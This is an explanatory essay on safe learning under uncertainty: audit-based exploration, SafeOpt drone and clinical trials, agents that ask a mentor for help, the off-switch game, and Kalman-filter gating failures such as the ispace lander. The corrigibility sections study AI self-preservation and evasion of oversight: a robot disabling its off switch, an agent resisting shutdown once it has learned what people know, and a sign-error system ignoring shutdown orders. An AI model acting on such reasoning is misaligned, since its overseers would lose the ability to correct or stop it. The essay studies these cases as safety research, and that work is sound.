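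The hopeful prior is one way to keep an agent trying, but it increases losses on actions that really are bad. If the true success rate is 40%, the agent with the uniform prior makes five attempts on average before stopping and loses 1, while the agent with five extra successes makes 30 attempts and loses 6. An action with a 60% success rate is worth 200 over 1,000 opportunities, and the hopeful prior cuts the chance of losing most of that from 67% to 9%. It saves about 115 on each good action and loses an extra 5 on each bad one, so it is the better choice unless bad actions outnumber good ones by more than twenty to one. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in organisations, where slower or less precise learning protects promising novelties but also prolongs bad projects.

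Audits work differently because they continue after the gate closes. Suppose the agent tries a random 1% of the cases it would otherwise decline. If the action succeeds 60% of the time, the agent needs five audits on average before successes catch up with failures and the gate reopens, which takes about 500 opportunities. The gate may close again, and over the agent's whole life it closes twice on average, so the agent misses about 1,000 opportunities. Without audits, two agents in three would eventually stop and miss all the rest. If the action succeeds only 40% of the time, the audits produce about 2 more failures than successes per 1,000 opportunities, plus a few more whenever a lucky run reopens the gate for a while.

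An audit also estimates how many of the cases the gate refuses would have turned out well. If a lender approves a random 100 of the 10,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse, and 60 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of the whole group would have repaid, give or take 10 percentage points. No amount of data on ordinarily approved loans could provide that figure without further assumptions. The sample has to be random, because if loan officers pick the applicants who look most promising, the result describes only those applicants.

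Random trials are the oldest remedy in the theory. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a learner that finds out whether an apple is good only if it accepts it. According to Jiang and colleagues, the paper's method takes any ordinary learning procedure and randomly turns some of its rejections into acceptances, less often over time. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner can do without randomness but sometimes makes many more mistakes as a result. Suppose the best available rule would make k mistakes in T rounds. For the harder problems that are still learnable, a randomised learner's mistakes grow roughly as k + √T, and a deterministic learner's as √(kT). With k = 100 and a million rounds, these are 1,100 and 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

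Upper confidence bounds direct trials to where they are most informative. The agent compares the threshold with the highest value that the evidence still makes plausible, rather than with its estimate. If that value is the estimate plus two standard deviations, the bound in the worked example is 0.80 after one failure and 0.53 after three in a row, so the agent continues. The earliest it can stop is after four straight failures, which have a 2.6% chance of happening. The agent using the plain estimate had a 40% chance of stopping after its first attempt.

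Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to lending and similar problems. Their method accepts an applicant if the predicted value plus a bonus for uncertainty is above the cutoff, and the bonus is largest for applicants unlike those accepted before. The multiplier on the bonus grows slowly over time, so the lender eventually accepts some applicants of a type it has long refused. They compare this with a lender that accepts everyone for a trial period and then freezes its model. To reduce the average loss to ε, the frozen model takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds and the adaptive one about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is a million rounds for the frozen model and ten thousand for the adaptive one, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The adaptive method also beat several common alternatives on benchmark datasets.

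Accepting cases at random does not always help. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Sculley on email spam, where apple tasting with random acceptances did worse than a greedy filter that learned only from the messages it let through. One possible reason is that spam and legitimate mail share so many words with accepted messages that the filter can correct most of its errors anyway, so random acceptances mostly let in spam. Before auditing every kind of declined case, an operator could check which kinds resemble few accepted cases and audit those more often.

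Other agents get feedback only when they abstain. For example, a small device may classify easy inputs itself and send hard ones to a large model on a server, whose answers it can treat as correct. Many agents that defer to a person are also in this position, since the person's decision shows what the right action was, while an action taken without asking may go unchecked. The danger in these cases is that the threshold drifts, because the agent doesn't see the errors in actions it takes on its own.

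Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, add random abstentions as checks. If the device abstains at random with probability p, it makes up to about pT unnecessary requests in T rounds and typically catches a faulty rule after about 1/p mistakes. In a million rounds, checking 1% of cases means up to about 10,000 unnecessary requests and around 100 mistakes from a faulty rule. Checking 0.1% means up to about 1,000 unnecessary requests and around 1,000 mistakes. The paper proves that no method can avoid this kind of trade-off, at least in how unnecessary requests and mistakes grow with T.

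A language-model agent can fall into either trap if some part of the system learns from the agent's outcomes, such as a log of success rates that determines which tools the agent may use without approval. If nothing learns from outcomes, a few failures can't make the agent abandon a good action, but the agent also can't discover that an action it declines has become safe. The percentages in the worked example would not apply to a language-model agent, because they assume independent attempts with a constant success rate.

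### How SafeOpt decides what a robot may try

Learning through audits or optimism involves some failures, but even one may be unacceptable for a robot tuning its own flight controller. SafeOpt, an algorithm first published in 2015, lets the robot try only settings that it can certify as safe beforehand.

The robot starts with at least one setting that engineers know to be safe, though that setting may perform badly. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how every other setting would perform. Its predictions are less certain for settings further from those the robot has tried. For each setting, the algorithm computes lower and upper bounds that lie β standard deviations below and above the prediction, where β is the confidence multiplier.

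The safe set contains the settings whose lower bound meets the safety limit. Some are expanders, meaning that a good enough result there would certify at least one new setting as safe. Others could be the best setting, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound so far. The robot tries the expander or possible best setting with the widest bounds, updates the model, and repeats.

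SafeOpt and the lender with an uncertainty bonus both build an interval around their prediction, but they compare opposite ends of it with the threshold. The lender acts if the upper end passes, so it tries more when it is uncertain. SafeOpt acts only if the lower end passes, which makes it more cautious under uncertainty. It can still learn about new settings, but only by inferring from safe ones nearby.

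This is also why it can't reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. For example, a controller might have one knob that runs from 0 to 10. Settings up to 5 are safe, those between 5 and 7 would crash the robot, and those from 7 upwards are safe again, with the best at 8. The margin is how far the robot is from the safety limit at a given setting, and turning the knob by one unit changes it by at most L. The original version of SafeOpt certifies a new setting if a known safe setting has a margin large enough to absorb the largest possible drop between the two.

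The margin reaches zero at 5, so at any setting a below 5 it is at most L(5 − a). To certify 8 from a, the robot needs a margin of at least L(8 − a), which is 3L more than it can have. More trials sharpen the estimates but do not reduce this shortfall. The safe set grows until it is close to 5 and then stops, even though a better safe setting exists.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, acknowledge that the search may never find the best setting if it lies in a safe region separate from the starting one. Because of this limit, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, promise only to come close to the best setting that a robot could reach through a chain of certified steps. A robot with the same starting knowledge can't do better without risking a violation. The stall comes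 from what the robot is allowed to assume, so choosing trials more cleverly would not end it.

Over-wide bounds cause a slower kind of stall. Suppose that certifying the next setting requires the lower bound at the current one to be no more than 0.1 below its true margin, and that each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. After n repeated measurements the standard error is 0.2/√n, so the robot typically needs

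β × 0.2/√n ≤ 0.1.

With β = 2 that takes 16 trials, and with β = 4 it takes 64. Doubling the multiplier quadruples the number of trials, and the robot has to repeat them at each step outwards. If its trials or battery power are limited, it may never get far from where it started.

The safety proof requires the multiplier to be B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). B limits how irregular the unknown function can be, σ is the measurement noise, γ is the most information that the trials so far could have provided, and δ is the permitted probability of any violation over the whole run. The multiplier grows with the number of trials because γ does. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that it may be too conservative for real experiments, and they use a constant instead. A constant roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, but not the chance of a failure somewhere in the whole run.

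Sui and colleagues ran simulations comparing their algorithm, StageOpt, with a method that controls risk one step at a time. Both had a total failure allowance of 10% over 100 trials, which left the other method only 0.1% per trial. It explored so cautiously that it failed to find the best setting. StageOpt first expands the safe region, then looks for the best setting inside it. In the simulations, it expanded the region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner, but like SafeOpt, it can't cross a gap.

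### Flights with a quadrotor and a trial on a patient

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to move one meter sideways, and the algorithm scored five seconds of each flight. It could choose from 10,000 combinations of two controller settings, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The safety rule required performance to stay at or above a set limit, and β was 2.

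The first trials were close to the starting setting. Once the model provided a rough estimate of the safe region, the trials spread out towards the region's edges, then concentrated around the best settings. After 30 trials the drone had a smooth, fast response, and no trial had fallen below the limit. An ordinary optimiser with the same model would have begun with the most uncertain setting, which makes the drone unstable.

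Thirty trials without a violation are encouraging but too few to rule out rare failures. Even if the trials had been independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate was below about 10%. The multiplier of 2 is also not very strict. If the model's errors are normally distributed, a setting at the edge of certification has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and 30 independent trials there would include at least one violation about half the time. The drone did better partly because most of its trials were well inside the safe region.

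In Berkenkamp and colleagues' later experiments, one drone did crash. They had defined safety by how closely the drone followed the desired position. More aggressive settings followed it more closely but also amplified measurement noise, and the algorithm kept certifying them as safe until a serious crash ended the experiment. After the researchers added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, the search stopped expanding before it broke that limit or the one on position error. The fault lay in the safety measure, which did not capture what makes a drone crash, rather than in the confidence bounds. A larger β would have slowed the search towards the dangerous settings without making them safe.

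In another experiment, the drone flew in a circle with a radius of one meter. The algorithm tuned it at 1 meter per second and then used what it had learned to find safe settings at higher speeds. It reached 1.8 meters per second, beyond which the drone would have strayed too far from its path. Aggressive settings that worked well in slow flight became unsafe in fast flight, so settings certified as safe in one set of conditions may be unsafe in another. If no setting is known to be safe in the current conditions, the robot can stop and ask an expert.

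Sui and colleagues also tested StageOpt clinically, using it to choose patterns of spinal cord stimulation that would help one paralysed patient grip objects without causing pain or other harm. The team ran 564 trials over ten weeks, and the algorithm tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, it was finding patterns that worked better than the physicians' own best choice. Caution delayed this improvement, because most of the ten weeks went into expanding the safe region.

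These results do not show how SafeOpt would behave over years. Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's response to stimulation stayed the same, although patients can recover or get worse. In the version of SafeOpt with the full proof, the safe set never shrinks, so a setting certified in a drone's first week stays certified even if its rotors wear out. Engineers can give old measurements less weight, which widens the bounds again and may push the robot back towards its starting settings. This makes the robot safer, but it must then keep running trials to retain the settings it has already certified.

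*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a recent successor by Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, adds a further condition for robots that may slip or skid and so miss the intended place. A place counts as safe only if the robot can get there without passing through danger and is guaranteed a safe way back. This prevents the robot from getting stuck at a safe spot, but it also rules out places that would be fine to visit and hard to return from. The method requires the probability of each slip in advance.

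### When a stall is the right price of safety

The decision to risk a trial outside the certified region should depend on what a failure would destroy and how long the benefit would last. Suppose the settings beyond the gap would save 1 unit per flight over the next 1,000 flights, and an untested setting there has an even chance of being safe. Trying it gains 500 on average. If the only possible loss is a drone worth 300, the average loss is 150, so the engineers should clear the room and try it. If the drone flies near people and a crash would mean a loss of a million, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 1,000. The robot's measurements from its side of the gap could not establish that the chance is that low, so it should stay within the certified region.

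Lending is usually at the low-harm end of this scale. A default costs the lender a limited amount, and what the lender learns applies to thousands of later applicants, so caution alone is a weak reason to refuse a whole group forever. A default can also harm the borrower, which is a reason to keep audit loans small. For a spam filter, the balance depends on the message. Delivering a random sample of suspected advertisements is harmless, but suspected malware could do damage in an employee's inbox, so it would be better for a specialist to open that sample in isolation.

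Some stalls do not make an agent any safer. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if engineers set the safety limit equal to the starting controller's performance, the algorithm cannot certify any neighbouring setting, so the safe set never grows. The limit has to be somewhat lower than that performance. An operator who requires an agent never to do worse than it does today, even briefly, in effect prevents it from learning.

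Engineers can often get the missing evidence without letting the robot take the risk. They can test settings in a simulator or fly the drone on a tether. If someone already knows a safe setting on the far side of the gap, engineers can give SafeOpt that setting as a second starting point to expand from. Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive is no substitute for these methods, because declined actions produce no outcomes.

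## Agents that ask a mentor before an irreversible action

SafeOpt's robot could learn about untried settings only from safe ones nearby. An agent that can ask a mentor who already knows the safe action does not have this limit and does not have to take the risk itself. But people's time is scarce, so the agent should need less help as it learns, without becoming more likely to cause irreparable harm.

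*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the chance, from 0 to 1, of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the deployment. A single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero, whereas most learning algorithms maximise a sum, in which later gains can make up for an early mistake.

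The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### What the guarantee promises

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the planned number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor can approach zero. So over a long enough deployment, the agent is almost as safe as the mentor and rarely asks for help. The proof relies on two main assumptions.

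First, the mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, suppose each policy in the class treats only patients whose blood pressure is above some cutoff. Given two patients, no such policy treats only the one with lower blood pressure, so the dimension is 1. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem holds as long as the inputs are not too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, must be finite for the theorem to hold.

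The second assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If two inputs are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other lowers the payoff by at most L × D, where L is a constant. For example, if L is 0.1 per millimetre, using the mentor's action for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray on a 3.1 mm spot adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

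Local generalization is not enough without a learnable policy. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with L = 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. The agent therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each of which adds an average of 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would face no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every agent whose query rate falls to zero eventually becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

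When the mentor's policy is learnable, the algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and uses the weights to propose an action. It then looks for an earlier query in which the mentor chose that action for a similar input. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random with a small fixed probability, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. The random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

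A guarantee of low regret means little unless the mentor is extremely safe, because regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps without one. An agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would then have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

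In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work. They illustrate the difficulty with two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent cannot work out which door to choose on its own, but a mentor can tell it. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Its average reward per step still approaches the mentor's, and its query rate falls to zero.

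The query rate can fall very slowly. In the 2025 paper, it shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each input. For a million steps, the rate is about 3% when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10. Halving it takes a deployment 16 times as long when n is 1 and about 4 million times as long when n is 10. According to the paper, the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, but an initial set of data could improve them a lot. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two inputs are, which nobody yet knows how to do for inputs as varied as those of a language-model agent.

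### Other ways to be cautious

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a stricter standard called "knows what it knows" learning. The learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but every other answer has to be accurate, with high probability over the whole run. In the simplest version, it starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. It answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise asks for the right answer, which eliminates at least one of them. With 1,000 hypotheses, it asks at most 999 times and is never wrong. A learner that goes with the majority and hears the right answer each time makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the list. To avoid those nine mistakes, the first learner may have to ask hundreds of times, which is worthwhile if any of the mistakes could be catastrophic.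 The agent of Plaut and colleagues falls between these two learners, since it makes some mistakes but only where they should do little harm.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case it considers plausible. It assigns probabilities to many models of the world and selects the most probable ones, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models and chooses the plan with the highest score.

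Suppose an agent has three models of the world, with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all three. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second, and 0 in the third, where it causes a disaster. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the new action, because its worst case there is 0.8. With β = 0.97, it also considers the third model and stays with the familiar action.

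To decide whether to let the mentor choose the action, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor's result in that world would exceed the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. It can also surpass the mentor, whereas the agents of Plaut and colleagues only learn to imitate theirs.

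Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event, even one its designers never thought to describe. The chance of failure over the agent's whole life is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world except that all rewards stop once the event happens. If w is one in a million, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. If the mentor chooses the actions at first, w can rise considerably before the agent starts making its own choices. The calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. The results about performance and deferral do not include rates, so an operator cannot use them to predict what will happen after a year.

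*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent can act, which earns a reward of at most 1 but risks an unlimited loss, or abstain, which earns zero and teaches it nothing. It has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. The algorithm sets a trusted region around these inputs, acts there unless the evidence already shows harm, and abstains everywhere else. If the distribution of inputs stays fixed, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible choices falls to zero. But if every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would help. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should then abstain every time, so a permanent stall is the best it can do without help.

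### If the mentor or the world changes

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues allow inputs to shift during the deployment, even in response to what the agent does. An unfamiliar input fails the similarity check and the agent asks, so a shift in the inputs mainly takes more of the mentor's time. But the guarantees assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. If the right action for a familiar input changes, the agent has no reason to ask, because the input still looks familiar.

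The agent keeps making random queries with the same probability at every step of a planned deployment, although the query rate falls to zero as the planned length grows. These queries are audits that would reveal a change in the mentor's answers, but there is a problem with how the algorithm uses them.

Suppose a medical agent has a planned deployment of a million steps and asks its mentor at random 3.2% of the time. After 200,000 steps, the hospital changes its protocol for 1% of cases. By then, the agent has seen about 2,000 of these cases and asked at random about 63 of them. In the 2025 algorithm, each answer divides the weight of a policy that disagrees by about 2.7, so a policy with the new protocol has had its weight divided about 63 more times than one with the old protocol. The weights become equal after about 63 answers that favor the new protocol, which takes another 200,000 steps.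 Until then, the agent follows the old protocol in nearly all of another 2,000 cases. If the change came after the halfway point, the agent would probably never switch to the new protocol.

But the first contrary answer typically arrives within about 32 affected cases. An operator who compared the random answers with the agent's proposed actions would see a run of disagreements long before the weights changed, and could reset the weights. Giving old answers less weight would also help, though the proof covers neither change.

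A longer planned deployment delays the first warning. With a planned length of a billion steps, the random query rate in this example drops to about 0.56%, and the first contrary answer comes after about 178 affected cases instead of 32. An operator who expects changes should therefore set a minimum random query rate, based on how many errors they can tolerate before someone notices.

The simple "knows what it knows" learner has no such protection. Once a single hypothesis remains, it never asks again, even if the world changes. Cohen and Hutter's agent can in principle cope with change, because its models may depend on the whole history and can include worlds or mentors that change on a certain date. But the guarantee that it will match the mentor holds only in the limit, so it may perform badly for any number of years first.

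A more practical design leaves the decision to reduce supervision with a person. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of autonomy. From lowest to highest, a person does the task, approves each action beforehand, watches and can intervene, or is absent. The robot learns from approvals and interventions which level is most efficient in each situation, but it needs permission to try a new level. At the highest level, nobody approves or overrides its actions, so it stops receiving the feedback it used to reach that level. Permission would need an expiry date to protect against later changes.

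### The off-switch game

The agents described so far ask a mentor because they do not know which action is safe. An agent may also be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off.

The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has only partial information about what that is. It has three choices. It can act immediately and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

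Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot gains 2 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

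The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If p is the probability that the action is good, and acting is better than switching off, the gain from deferring is 20(1 − p). At p = 0.999 the gain is 0.02, so the robot stops deferring if asking lowers its payoff by more than that. This is the earlier cost rule, with a loss of 20 from a wrong action.

The robot can become that confident through ordinary success over a long deployment. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior for p, and the person approves its first k proposals. Its estimate is then (k + 1)/(k + 2), and the gain from asking is 20/(k + 2). If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the robot stops asking after 199 approvals in a row. If the person's preferences change later, the robot will not find out by asking, just as one-sided feedback kept lenders from correcting their mistakes.

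Human error makes the robot stop deferring even sooner. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 10p(1 − q) − 20(1 − p)q. At p = 0.9, the robot should still wait unless the person is wrong more than about 18% of the time. At p = 0.999, an error rate of 0.2% is enough to make acting alone better, even with no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

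Making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies does not help much, because the robot then defers more but produces less value for the person. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Like the original paper, it leaves repeated interactions for future work, so neither shows how deferral changes over a long deployment.

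In practice, an agent can stop asking without disabling anything, although the game treats the two as one choice. An operator who can interrupt an agent that no longer asks still has a useful safeguard, but only if the agent does not resist the interruption. The agent's confidence also affects whether it resists.

### Confident for the wrong reasons

An agent that stops deferring because it has learned what people want is working as intended. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if its confidence comes from a programming error. (CIRL is the theory of robots that learn a person's goals by cooperating with them, on which the off-switch game builds.)

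In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. One system in ten has a sign error in its code, which turns the −50 into +54. The faulty system is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person does, even if they order it to shut down. The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. Since the largest possible gain is 2, the system does more harm than good on average.

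Designing the system to obey the shutdown order fixes this example. The person orders the safe action first and shuts the system down if it does something else, which gives an expected result of 0.9. But a faulty system that can avoid situations where the person could give the order may do so for even a trivial gain. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should require as little as possible to be correct, ideally only one small module that engineers can verify, rather than the system's whole model of human preferences.

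*Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a broader objection. An agent that defers because people know something it doesn't could instead resist shutdown, learn what they know by observing them, and then act on its own. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason left to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

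This could happen with the earlier numbers. If the robot can disable its switch and then find out whether the action is good without losing anything, it gets 9, the same as from deferring to a person who is never wrong. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, deferring is worth 8.45, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that their result assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on both the agent's calibration and its other sources of information.

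Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, replied to the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He maintained that the agent would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper, and that the argument has to follow how the agent's beliefs gradually converge from a weak starting point. He also argued that machines learning human values is real progress, because it is much easier than writing all those values down. Yudkowsky agreed that it is progress towards a machine that has the right goals, but answered that if the learning rule settles on the wrong values, the agent will pursue those and still resist shutdown.

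The disagreement is largely about whether designers can get the agent's starting beliefs right. If the agent gives some probability to people's true preferences and interprets their behaviour correctly, more evidence should bring it closer to what they want, and its refusal to shut down might be in their interest. MIRI accepts on its page that good enough starting beliefs would solve the problem. If the true preferences are missing or the agent misreads the evidence, further learning only makes it more confident in a mistake. Carey's sign error is an example, and the off-switch game does not protect against it. Russell's reply is strongest early in a deployment, while the agent still has much to learn, and the objection gets stronger as the agent's uncertainty runs out.

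It is also unclear how to give today's language models this kind of uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten points out that the usual training methods offer no natural way to add it. Russell replied that this problem applies only to deep learning systems, and that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

Some researchers have looked for reasons to accept shutdown that still hold as an agent becomes more certain about human preferences. According to *The Veto Variable*, Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so they have no reason to avoid being switched off early. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi penalises first moves that permanently remove later options. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's framework as lexicographic, meaning that higher-ranked goals always come first, however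 much the agent could gain on lower-ranked ones. Such an agent could be certain about human preferences and still accept correction.

A designer can apply the same idea to an ordinary uncertainty gate by making the agent ask even when its confidence is high enough to act without asking. Suppose asking reduces utility by 0.1 and the agent puts the probability that its action is good at 0.999. By that estimate, the expected benefit of asking, before subtracting the 0.1, is only 0.02. But if the designer assigns probability x to the agent being badly miscalibrated, with a true probability of 0.9, the expected benefit is 2x + 0.02(1 − x). This exceeds 0.1 once x is above about 4%, so even a modest doubt about the agent's calibration can justify continuing to ask.

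## Navigation filters that stop listening to their sensors

The medical agent in the earlier example kept following an outdated protocol because its mentor's old answers outweighed the new ones. Navigation software on spacecraft and drones can fail in the same way even when the sensors work perfectly. The software combines each new reading with an existing estimate, and if it assigns too little uncertainty to that estimate, new readings hardly change it.

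Navigation systems usually use the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The Apollo spacecraft used it to navigate to the Moon. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes how weather forecasters use versions of it to combine observations with models that can have about a billion variables.

### One number and its uncertainty

Suppose a filter tracks the height of a hovering drone. It stores an estimate and a variance P, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. The sensor's readings have noise with variance R. When a reading arrives, the filter computes the gain

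K = P/(P + R),

moves the estimate that fraction of the way towards the reading, and reduces the variance to (1 − K)P.

If the estimate is 10 meters with P = 4, and a sensor with R = 1 gives 12 meters, the gain is 0.8. The estimate moves to 11.6 and P falls to 0.8. The next reading gets a gain of 0.44, the third 0.31, and the hundredth about 0.01. These gains depend on the number of readings and the noise the designer assumed, but not on the values of the readings. If the sensor starts giving 20 meters, P keeps shrinking just as it would have otherwise.

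A filter that starts with no information and assumes the height never changes computes a running average. After n readings, its gain is 1/n and its variance P is R/n, where R is the variance of the sensor noise. If the true height then jumps, the filter needs another n readings to close half the gap, and 9n to close nine tenths of it. Suppose the drone takes one reading a second and hovers for an hour before a gust lifts it by 1 meter. An hour later, the estimate is still half a meter off. Over that hour, with R = 1, the typical error implied by P drops from 1.7 centimeters to 1.2.

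### When a gate discards good readings

A filter that accepts every reading has a different weakness, because a single wild reading can distort its estimate for a long time. The filter assumes that sensor noise follows a normal distribution. Walsh (2024) points out in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* that only 0.3% of such noise lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, so the filter overcorrects when it meets an outlier. Engineers therefore often add a gate that discards any reading too far from the estimate. A typical limit is three times √(P + R), the standard deviation of the gap between reading and estimate if the filter's assumptions hold. This gate uses uncertainty to control what the agent learns, unlike most of the gates discussed so far, which control what it does.

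Suppose that the measurement noise variance R is 1, the filter has run so long that its estimate variance P is near zero, and the true height jumps by 4. The gate accepts only readings within 3 of the old estimate. Correct readings now scatter around 4 above that estimate, so the gate accepts only the 16% whose noise is below −1. Those readings average about 2.5 above the old estimate, so they also understate the jump. As a result, the estimate at first moves at only a tenth of the speed it would have without the gate.

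A larger error makes the gate reject more of the correct readings that could fix it. After a jump of 6, about one correct reading in 740 gets through, and after a jump of 8, about one in 3.5 million.

The accepted readings look normal on their own, so the share of readings the filter rejects is a much better sign of trouble. A healthy filter rejects about 0.3%. But a broken sensor also causes a long run of rejections, so a high count shows only that the sensor and the estimate disagree. Another source of information is needed to tell which one is wrong.

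The Japanese company ispace lost a Moon lander in April 2023 because its software rejected correct altitude readings. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a crater rim about 3 kilometers high. The measurement was so far from the software's estimate that the software treated the sensor as faulty and discarded its altitude data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 meter per second, as planned for touchdown, while it was still about 5 kilometers up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

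ispace's chief technology officer told SpaceNews that the gate was a deliberate protection against sensor failure. The company had originally planned to land on a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the new terrain. Permanently discarding a sensor's data is reasonable if the sensor has broken, but the software could not tell whether the sensor had broken or the lander had passed over a cliff.

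Japan lost its X-ray satellite Hitomi in 2016 after a similar rejection, which JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs. A Kalman filter estimated the false rotation rate in the satellite's gyroscope readings by comparing them with those from a star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars. After each turn to a new target, the filter restarted with a high gain so that it would settle quickly. The estimate normally rose briefly and then fell. On 26 March the star tracker dropped out before the estimate fell, leaving it at 21.7 degrees an hour.

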